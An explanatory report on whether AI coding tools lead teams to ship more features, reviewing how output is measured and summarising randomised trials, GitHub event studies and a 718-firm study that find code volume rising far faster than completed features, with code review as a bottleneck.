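# Do AI coding tools lead teams to ship more features, and why does the workload not fall?

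## What counts as shipping a feature, and what do AI coding tools do?

AI coding tools are programs that write, change or test software, starting from half-typed code or a request in ordinary language. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, was the first to spread widely, and it suggested code as the developer typed. Newer tools take a whole task and return finished code. Companies pay for these tools largely because they hope to deliver more features with their existing staff. A feature is any change to a product that gives users something new they can do or notice.

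Much of the argument over AI coding tools comes from people counting code but talking about features. The difference matters because the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026).

### One button, from idea to use

A small feature might be a button that lets people export a report to PDF. Someone first decides that the button is worth building, perhaps after several customers complain, and writes it up as an issue, which is one task in the team's work tracker. If the button is part of a larger plan, such as a new reporting page, the issue is grouped with others under an epic, the tracker's entry for a whole project or feature. A developer picks up the issue and opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where her unfinished work can't affect anyone else. There she writes the button, the code that lays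 out the pages, and a few tests. As she works, she saves commits, each of which is a described and reversible set of changes. The button might take four commits or fifteen, depending mostly on her habits.

When the button works on her machine, she opens a pull request, which bundles her commits and submits them for review before they join the main code. A colleague reads the changes, asks what happens when a table is wider than the page, and waits for a fix. Then one of them merges the branch. The button is now in the product's code, but no customer has it yet. The team still has to put out a release, a packaged version with a number and usually a list of changes. GitHub's *About releases*, a help page from the dominant host of software projects, describes releases as "deployable software iterations". After the release, a customer still has to find the button and press it.

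Researchers can measure the middle of this path far better than its ends. Demirer and colleagues measure six layers (lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases), all of which GitHub records. The decision to build the button is recorded in an issue, if anywhere, and only the company's own usage data would show whether anyone exported a PDF.

### What the counts miss

Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count and probably the worst. Suppose one developer writes a page-layout routine in 80 lines and another pads it to 400. Replacing the longer version with the shorter one improves the product but shrinks the codebase by 320 lines. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a study of Copilot among developers with disabilities, avoids this problem by adding deleted lines to new ones, since it treats deleting code as work too. The replacement then counts as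 480 lines, which is a fair record of activity but doesn't show whether customers have a new feature, such as PDF export.

Rewarding developers for lines of code "leads to bloated software", according to the researcher Nicole Forsgren, quoted by DX, which sells developer analytics. One developer interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) would instead look at "the criticality of the work". *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) points out that the share of AI suggestions developers accept, a popular measure in the tools' early days, is not very informative either.

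Commits avoid some of this, since each one holds a related set of changes. Demirer and colleagues use weekly commits as their main measure of task-level work. But a developer who commits every twenty minutes will have a higher count than one who commits only at the end of the day.

Pull requests are easy to split. The button could go in as one pull request or as three, one each for the layout routine, the button and the tests. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had to take seriously the possibility that engineers might split their work to raise the count, because the software company they studied had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per head within twelve months. Pull requests also vary widely in importance. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives the example of a developer who writes ten in a day,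 nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. Margaret-Anne Storey, co-author of a widely used framework for measuring developers' work, told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, that she and her co-authors do not recommend the count as a metric.

A newer problem is that pull request data can miss work and reviews. A pull request groups changes for merging, gives reviewers somewhere to discuss them, records the reasons for a change, shows who proposed and approved it, and lets outsiders offer code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, describe how some of these functions are moving elsewhere. AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, and some projects have responded by restricting or disabling pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, disabled them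 for its tool Delta, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. A dataset of new pull requests would omit that work. And if a developer reviews code in a conversation with an agent, a researcher who looks for review comments on the pull request will wrongly record the change as unreviewed.

Releases come closest to what users get, but a release can contain one feature, fifty features, or only repairs. Some releases never reach ordinary users. GitHub's post *Release Your Software* (2013) explains how to mark alphas, betas and release candidates as pre-releases, and a careless count includes them. Many companies also track deployment frequency (how often they successfully release to production) and lead time for changes (how long a commit takes to reach production). A team could do well on both measures while shipping only small fixes.

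*Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, from the engineering analytics vendor Jellyfish, uses a different measure, epics shipped per 100 engineers. It also reports the median size of an epic, since a team can finish more epics by making each one smaller. Counting epics is closer to counting features than counting pull requests is, but the result still depends on how each company organises its tracker.

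### Four quantities that public debate mixes up

Suppose an AI tool reduces the time per task, so that a developer writes the PDF button in three hours instead of six. Output per developer, meaning how much code she writes in a week, rises only if she spends the spare hours writing more. The number of features shipped per team also depends on whether colleagues can review the extra code and somebody can test and release it. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, warn that a developer who optimises only her own productivity may hurt her team's. Value to users is separate from all of these measures, since the PDF button is worth little to customers who wanted a spreadsheet export.

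An increase in one of these quantities does not by itself establish an increase in the next. Forsgren and colleagues point out that a large amount of code may be poor code, that good code may do nothing for the customer, and that a feature customers love may not help the business. They also note that higher activity can come from better tools or from long hours spent making up for bad planning, and you can't tell which from a count of activity alone.

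Even time per task is an unreliable measure, because people change which tasks they do once some take less time. METR (2026), a research group that studies what AI systems can do, gives a simple example. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she finishes four documents and eight pull requests. How much more productive is she?

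- Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day is √(documents × pull requests), it goes from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The estimates differ more when the tool is stronger. If the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. The gain in value falls between the other two when people divide their time well and know how much the tool helps them, which is a demanding assumption. METR calls work that someone takes on only because it takes less time with AI a "Cadillac task". Such work can make time savings look huge while adding very little value.

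METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, asking about the value of their work with AI as well as their speed. One question was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Such surveys are cheap and can cover questions that experiments cannot, but people are bad at estimating what they would have done without the tool. METR also defined value as what the worker, the team or its leadership would find valuable, so the survey did not directly measure value to customers.

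### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete, available from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. She starts the function that will create the PDF, the tool offers the next few lines, and she accepts, edits or ignores them. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and many developers began copying code in and out of a chat window. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their scheme because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides code.

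Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes the button in a sentence or two. The agent then searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while she watches and approves the changes. Cursor and Copilot offer this inside the code editor, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can be used from a command line or a separate window. Some papers call these tools "sync agents" because the developer and agent work at the same time.

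Autonomous agents, or "async agents", arrived in mid-2025. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer can assign to an issue as she would assign a colleague. Given the PDF issue, the agent starts on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer then reviews the result and can ask for revisions or merge it. The boundary between autonomous and interactive agents is blurred, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way. In practice, the two differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

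Agents can now independently complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, as METR noted in May 2026. Agents' pull requests range from simple edits to complex features built from scratch, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026).

### How researchers estimate an effect

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is weak evidence of what the tools do, because the most active developers tend to adopt them first and people often start using a tool just as they get busy. The main field studies use three designs to deal with this.

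In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with AI, or on which tasks. In February, METR (2026) described its trial with open-source developers, which randomises tasks. Each developer lists the tasks she plans to do, a random draw marks each one "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and she records how long it takes. Because the two groups of tasks differ only by chance, any difference in average time too large to be chance is the effect of the tool. The main weakness now is that some developers avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for this reason, and others declined to take part. The missing tasks and people are probably those with the most to gain, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit. Timing has also become difficult, because developers work on something else while an agent runs.

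An event study with matched controls uses records of developers' ordinary work. Demirer and colleagues line up adopters by the week in which each began using a tool, follow them from eleven weeks before to thirty weeks after, and pair each with a similar developer who never adopted it. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 16 while her match goes from 10 to 11, the estimate for that pair is 60% minus 10%, or 50 percentage points. The controls' figures come from exactly one year earlier, because an apparent non-adopter in 2025 may well have been using AI privately. The main weakness is activity bias: a developer may install a new tool because she is about to start a big project, and the estimate then wrongly attributes the project's extra output to the tool. To limit this, they choose controls who opened a pull request on the matching date, and they run the same analysis on tools without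 AI to measure the false effect. Their average percentage gain can also be much larger than the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

A similar method, staggered difference-in-differences, suits a single organisation where people adopt at different times. He and colleagues had monthly pull requests for 802 developers at one company. They took the change in each developer's output after she started using AI and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If the whole company began splitting its work into smaller pull requests and everyone's count rose 10%, that rise would cancel out. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters' output would have changed by as much as the comparison group's.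 This is its main weakness, because researchers can check the months before adoption but cannot rule out that the keenest developers changed their habits in the same month they adopted. If the effect grows over time, early adopters also distort the estimate, because their output is still rising when they serve as controls for later ones. He and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with methods that use only developers who have not yet adopted AI as controls. Such developers are becoming scarce, with only 36 people at the company still working without AI after the last model release in the study, in February 2026.

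## Do AI tools make individual developers faster?

In 2026, AI tools probably help developers finish coding tasks faster, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much faster. The best-known experiments used tools that are now out of date, and METR had trouble producing an update because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The results are also hard to compare because studies measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 indicators of productivity or something close to it, while a typical study uses about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. The main experiments measure either the time a task takes or the number of pull requests a developer completes. A developer who needs 20% less time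 per task could finish up to 25% more tasks, so percentages from the two kinds of experiment can't be compared directly.

### Early experiments with autocomplete

In 2023, GitHub's own researchers, Peng and colleagues, asked 95 developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. The result of this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field. It is a poor guide to ordinary work because the developers only had to pass automatic tests that they could see in advance, and the server probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

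In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, later published in the journal Management Science, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed randomised trials of Copilot among developers doing their normal jobs. Three companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. The final samples totalled 4,867 developers: 1,521 at Microsoft, 316 at the consultancy Accenture and 3,030 at an anonymous electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access months before everyone else. The manufacturer invited all its developers within a few weeks, in random order.

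Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The increase was estimated at 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The interval is wide, even with almost 5,000 developers, partly because many people ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, at Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups gained access. They estimate that the offer raised pull requests by 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true effect could be zero.

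The researchers estimate the effect of using Copilot by essentially dividing the effect of the offer by the share of people it persuaded to use the tool. If an offer raises average output by 5% and persuades a quarter of people, those users must have gained 20% on average. This works only if the offer did not affect people who ignored it, and dividing by a small share multiplies the noise as well as the effect. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative and extremely uncertain, and including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

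The gain is much smaller than in the web server exercise, which did not surprise Cui and colleagues. Copilot may help less with some kinds of real code, and coding is only part of developers' jobs, so they may spend some of the saved time on other things.

Newer staff seemed to gain more from AI tools. At Microsoft, developers with short tenure raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on whether output is measured in pull requests, commits or builds (test runs of the compiler). Longer-serving colleagues gained 8% to 13%. The differences were mostly too noisy to be statistically significant, but they raise the question of how much the tools help people who already know their code very well.

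### METR's early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a study with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The developers completed 246 real tasks from these projects, which took two hours on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

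Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

AI made these developers take 19% longer to complete tasks, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, their forecasts before the trial implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI. Afterwards, they thought it had taken 80 minutes, but it had taken 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists and machine learning researchers both predicting a little over 60 minutes.

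People can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on a constrained, well-defined task in which participants guessed that they had gained about 35%, less than their real gain. So it would be wrong to lower every self-reported gain by a fixed amount.

To find out why the developers had slowed down, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. The tools' unreliability plausibly contributed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and requesting, reading and rejecting the rest takes time. Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed,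 since only 44% of the developers had used it before.

The trial also shows why it matters to define the task before measuring productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared code from the ten developers who completed both tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they could not. Their pull requests contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Anyone counting lines would have concluded that AI made these developers much more productive, but they were taking longer to do their work.

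Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, so we can't infer much from it about the tools people use at the end of 2026. It is still good evidence that experienced developers can misjudge their own speed.

### The late-2025 trial and how it broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial.

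| METR trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 estimates are speedups, since a minus sign means less time. A 100-minute task would take the returning developers about 82 minutes and the new ones about 96. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. The change from +19% to −18% suggests that AI tools became more helpful, though the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

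METR doubts its own numbers mainly because developers avoided working without AI, which the study requires for about half of their tasks. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Developers who declined to take part in the trial tended to expect the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, the trial's estimate of the benefit is too low.

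Other developers held back tasks, which also makes the estimated speedup too low. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no time saved.

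Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. They probably dropped the tasks that were most tedious by hand, which leaves the quicker ones in the no-AI group and again understates how much time AI saves.

Running several agents at once made the recorded times unreliable, and the bias could go either way. For example, an agent might work for 40 minutes while the developer does something unrelated, and she might then spend 20 minutes checking the result. If she records 60 minutes, the trial misses most of the time she saved. If she records 20, she leaves out any attention she gave the agent while it worked, and the saving looks too large.

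The finished work also differed between the two conditions, for instance in code quality or the number of tests. A comparison of times understates the benefit of AI when it led developers to write more tests, and overstates the benefit when it led them to accept worse code.

METR judged the refusals and withheld tasks to be the most serious of these problems, and so considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It also notes that refusals and withholding seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall speedup of about 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. To test how large the bias could be, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers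 were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%.

That exercise is deliberately generous in assuming that the missing half would have gained as much as the best cases. But it can only use gains like those in the sample. If people withheld many tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, the true figure could be higher still, and no analysis of the remaining data can show whether they did.

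### Newer evidence from 2026

One way around the problem is to observe developers who choose their own tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading.

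Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and in-editor agent, so the 24% gain came on top of any gain from those tools. Its closeness to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for autocomplete therefore doesn't mean the tools had stopped improving.

The 24% figure comes from engineers who chose to adopt the tools rather than being randomly assigned to use them, as do the commit estimates in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested a false adoption date of October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, which is reassuringly close to zero. The check can't rule out that adopters started busier projects in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

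They then compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more, than in weeks when they did not use them. But a developer may use an agent most in the weeks when her work suits it, and the authors treat the pattern as an association only.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, gave all participants the same task, so they couldn't choose which tasks to leave out. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

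This is a large difference between two generations of model, at least on one task that suits AI well. But everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how either group would compare with people working without it. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no newer trial that makes that comparison for ordinary development work.

METR's other large study that autumn covered a whole company, Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in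 October 2026*, 2026). The estimate also describes how fast a laboratory's models improve rather than how long a developer takes to finish a task.

### Why faster work is worth less than it seems

Developers report much bigger gains than the experiments found. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times across three wordings of the question.

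A developer who works three times as fast takes 67% less time. Even the favourable end of the interval for returning developers in the late-2025 trial was 38% less time, or about 1.6 times as fast. Better tools and the tasks missing from the trial may each explain part of the difference.

But the survey has its own selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply. Only 87 of the respondents were software engineers, while 129 were academics or PhD students.

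Some respondents also appear to have exaggerated. Seven gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and adjusted for it, although they may have overcorrected.

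Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, a median value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. That month fell within the period when METR timed experienced developers and found that AI slowed them down. The people and the questions were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison is a reason for caution about recollections.

Even accurate answers about speed would overstate the value AI adds once people take on Cadillac tasks, which they do only because AI has made them take less time. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and normally completes ten small features, each of which takes four hours and is worth one point to her team. With AI, each feature takes three hours, so she finishes all ten in 30. She spends the other ten hours using an agent to build an internal dashboard that is worth four points and would have taken 60 hours by hand. She could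 accurately say that she did 100 hours of work in 40, or 2.5 times as much as before, but the value of her week's work rose only 40%, from ten points to 14.

- Her new week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI and now takes 40, so she is 2.5 times as fast.
- She used to produce ten points of value a week and now produces 14, which is 1.4 times as much.

She was right to skip the dashboard when building it by hand would have taken 15 hours per point, against four for a feature. She is right to build it now that AI has cut that to 2.5 hours per point, against three for a feature. Her answer of "2.5 times as fast" is also true, but it includes a saving of 50 hours on a dashboard that nobody would have spent 60 hours building by hand.

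If the dashboard turned out to be worth only two points, she would still be 2.5 times as fast, but the value of her work would have risen by just 20%. She would have done better to write more features, if the team needed them. METR notes that people choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and the early-2025 trial gives some idea of how wrong they can be about that.

The same problem affects the most striking production figures. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implied for the value of a researcher's work, using a standard formula from economics:

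output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, and code rises eightfold while all other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Extra code has strongly diminishing returns in this model because thinking, planning experiments and writing up results have not sped up.

The eightfold increase in lines may also overstate the increase in useful code. Kwa's rough central estimate from the early-2025 trial is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality. If so, the real increase in code is 4.4 times, and the gain in output falls to about 2.1 times. Some of the new code is also barely useful. For example, people at METR have generated a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one check. Kwa still thinks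 coding agents probably more than double an Anthropic researcher's output, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central guess. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

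## Do teams release more features when developers write more code?

Developers who start using AI coding tools seem to release more software, but the increase is small compared with the increase in code. The largest study of coding agents inside companies found no clear rise in the number of tasks or projects engineers finished, although its estimates don't rule out a rise of up to 12%.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in 2026. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub and counted their releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed whole companies and counted the issues and epics their engineers completed. These are indirect measures of features, so both studies need some interpretation.

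### Developers on GitHub

To measure the effect of AI tools, Demirer and colleagues first identified developers who used them. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. For agents, they combined Microsoft's usage data with traces that the tools leave in public code. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first change to such a file roughly dates her first use. Codex puts its work on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account. They found more than 100,000 adopters, about 14,000 of whom had adopted autocomplete, and compared each one with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier.

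People who start using an autonomous agent usually start using interactive agents much more too. Demirer and colleagues therefore count only the work that the autonomous agent submitted itself towards the effect of autonomous agents, and count the rest of these people's output towards the effect of interactive ones.

The table shows the average change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had faded.

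| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

(Some sums differ by a point because of rounding.)

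The gains shrink at almost every step. At these averages, a developer who made ten commits a week and ten releases a year would make about 21 commits a week and 12 releases a year with an interactive agent. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that remains at a later stage. From commits to releases, it is about a fifth for interactive agents (20 out of 109) and a little over a quarter for autocomplete (10 out of 36). Autonomous agents increase pull requests more than commits, probably because they deliver their work as pull requests.

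The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums in the last column. They are estimates of the combined effect of all three kinds of tool on someone who started with none. But the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted in 2025, so adding them assumes that each tool adds the same gain when combined with the others. Autonomous agents add nothing to the total for releases because they can't publish a release themselves. If they help indirectly, by finishing work that a developer then publishes, that help may already be part of the 20% for interactive agents, since many people in that group use both.

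AI tends to write longer code, which inflates counts of lines and files. Demirer and colleagues accept this but point out that longer code does not create extra commits or releases. The average commit also didn't get shorter after adoption, so developers were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

Release counts could understate the rise in features because many projects publish on a schedule. A project that publishes every month will have 12 releases a year however much code its developers write, so faster work would show up as more features in each release. In the example above, there are about 90 commits per release instead of 52. The GitHub data doesn't show whether the extra commits are new features, repairs or tidying.

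The averages also give a lot of weight to people who rarely write code. The least active quarter of agent users made 0.4 commits a week before adoption. Interactive agents raised that by 217%, which is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter made about 21 commits a week and gained 62%. A company with full-time developers should probably expect a gain closer to 62% than to 109%.

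The release figures come from a much smaller group than the commit figures. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues dropped everyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 25% of the autocomplete users and between 7% and 19% of the users of each agent. The estimates therefore exclude anyone who began to publish software only because AI made it easier.

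Results for releases also vary a lot between tools. Claude Code users published 29% more releases. The estimates for Codex (0.2%) and GitHub's interactive agent (1.3%) are close to zero, and neither is precise enough to rule out a modest gain or loss. These figures don't rank the tools fairly, because Claude Code runs mainly from a command line and may have attracted developers who were already more skilled.

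To measure activity bias, Demirer and colleagues used two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits jumped in the first week, by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker, and then mostly fell back. The long-run estimate was 14% for GitHub Pro, which they treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker. Since Docker may really help developers, they take 23% as an upper limit on the bias.

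Subtracting 23 points lowers the estimated gain from 109% to 86% for interactive agents and from 36% to 13% for autocomplete, so the autocomplete estimate is less certain. The randomised trials by Cui and colleagues offer some support, since their wide interval for pull requests includes the 11% in the table.

GitHub's overall activity fits the same pattern. Merged pull requests and new projects on the site both rose above their earlier trends from about the start of 2025, and pull requests did so by more.

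All of these estimates describe public code. Demirer and colleagues checked GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that they could identify only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent from public traces. The rest presumably used it on private code, where most companies keep their products. Demirer and colleagues also disclose that two of the paper's three authors are paid research consultants for Microsoft.

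The figures may have changed since May. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, cites a version of the paper that covers more than 500,000 developers and reports 240% more commits, 80% more projects and the same 30% more releases. If those figures are right, an even smaller share of the gain reaches users.

### Inside 718 companies

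For their August 2026 paper, Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish on 718 of its customer firms. The data cover about 300 million events, such as commits, completed issues and calendar meetings, from roughly 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms connect both their code and their issue trackers to Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first commit to the finished task.

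Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences to compare firms rather than individual developers. Before a company adopts new software, it usually has to run security checks, get legal approval and try the product on a small group, and some firms take far longer than others. Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm is growing, so the parallel trends assumption should hold. This is plausible, but a well-run engineering department might buy AI sooner and also improve faster for other reasons. In that case, their estimate of AI's benefits would be too high.

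They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, and at agents:

| Change after the firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Issues and epics completed | No significant change | No significant change |

Among the three code measures for assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three were significant for agents.

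Completed issues and epics are the closest measure of features in either study. In these data, an issue counts as complete once its code is in production, so it is closer to what customers receive than a merged pull request is. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents increased output by more than 12%.

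Suppose a firm's engineers open 1,000 pull requests and complete 500 issues a month. After the firm adopts agents, they open about 1,230 pull requests and complete at most 560 issues, perhaps still only 500. A 12% rise in completed issues would be worth having, so "no significant change" doesn't necessarily mean "no change". But even 12% is well short of the 30% rise in code.

The issues may have gotten bigger. If engineers now record as one issue work that would once have filled two, the count would stay flat while the product improved faster. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average prediction didn't change after firms adopted AI, so a large shift in the planned size of tasks is unlikely. The check could still miss extra work that nobody wrote into the tracker, such as more thorough tests or an internal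 tool that an engineer built on the side.

A preliminary version of the study covered 500 companies and also found no significant increase in features shipped. When Jellyfish announced it, the company suggested several other explanations. Engineers might spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code. Firms might also be cautious and use AI for bugs and maintenance instead of important features that customers see. Caution could explain why epics did not rise, but it is less convincing for issues, because teams normally record bugs and maintenance as issues too. If AI were helping engineers fix more bugs, the number of completed issues should have gone up.

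Jellyfish also thought it might be too early to see an effect. No firm in the August paper had used interactive agents for much more than a year. A large epic can take months to finish, and some of the code engineers wrote in early 2026 may belong to features that were released after the data ends.

Chen and Stratton's explanation is code review. After firms adopted agents, the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49% on average, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report on the study. Reviewers also left 35% more comments on each pull request. The share they sent back for changes almost doubled, from 13% to about 25%, according to Pipeline Mag.

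These increases compound. The firm with 1,000 pull requests a month used to send back 130 of them and now sends back about 25% of 1,230, or roughly 310. Total review comments rise by about two thirds, since there are 23% more pull requests with 35% more comments on each.

Firms had more people review code, raising the share of workers who do so by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms had also used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests.

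A higher rate of requested changes doesn't prove that the code got worse. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required a senior colleague to approve it. Such rules would lengthen reviews even if the code were as good as before.

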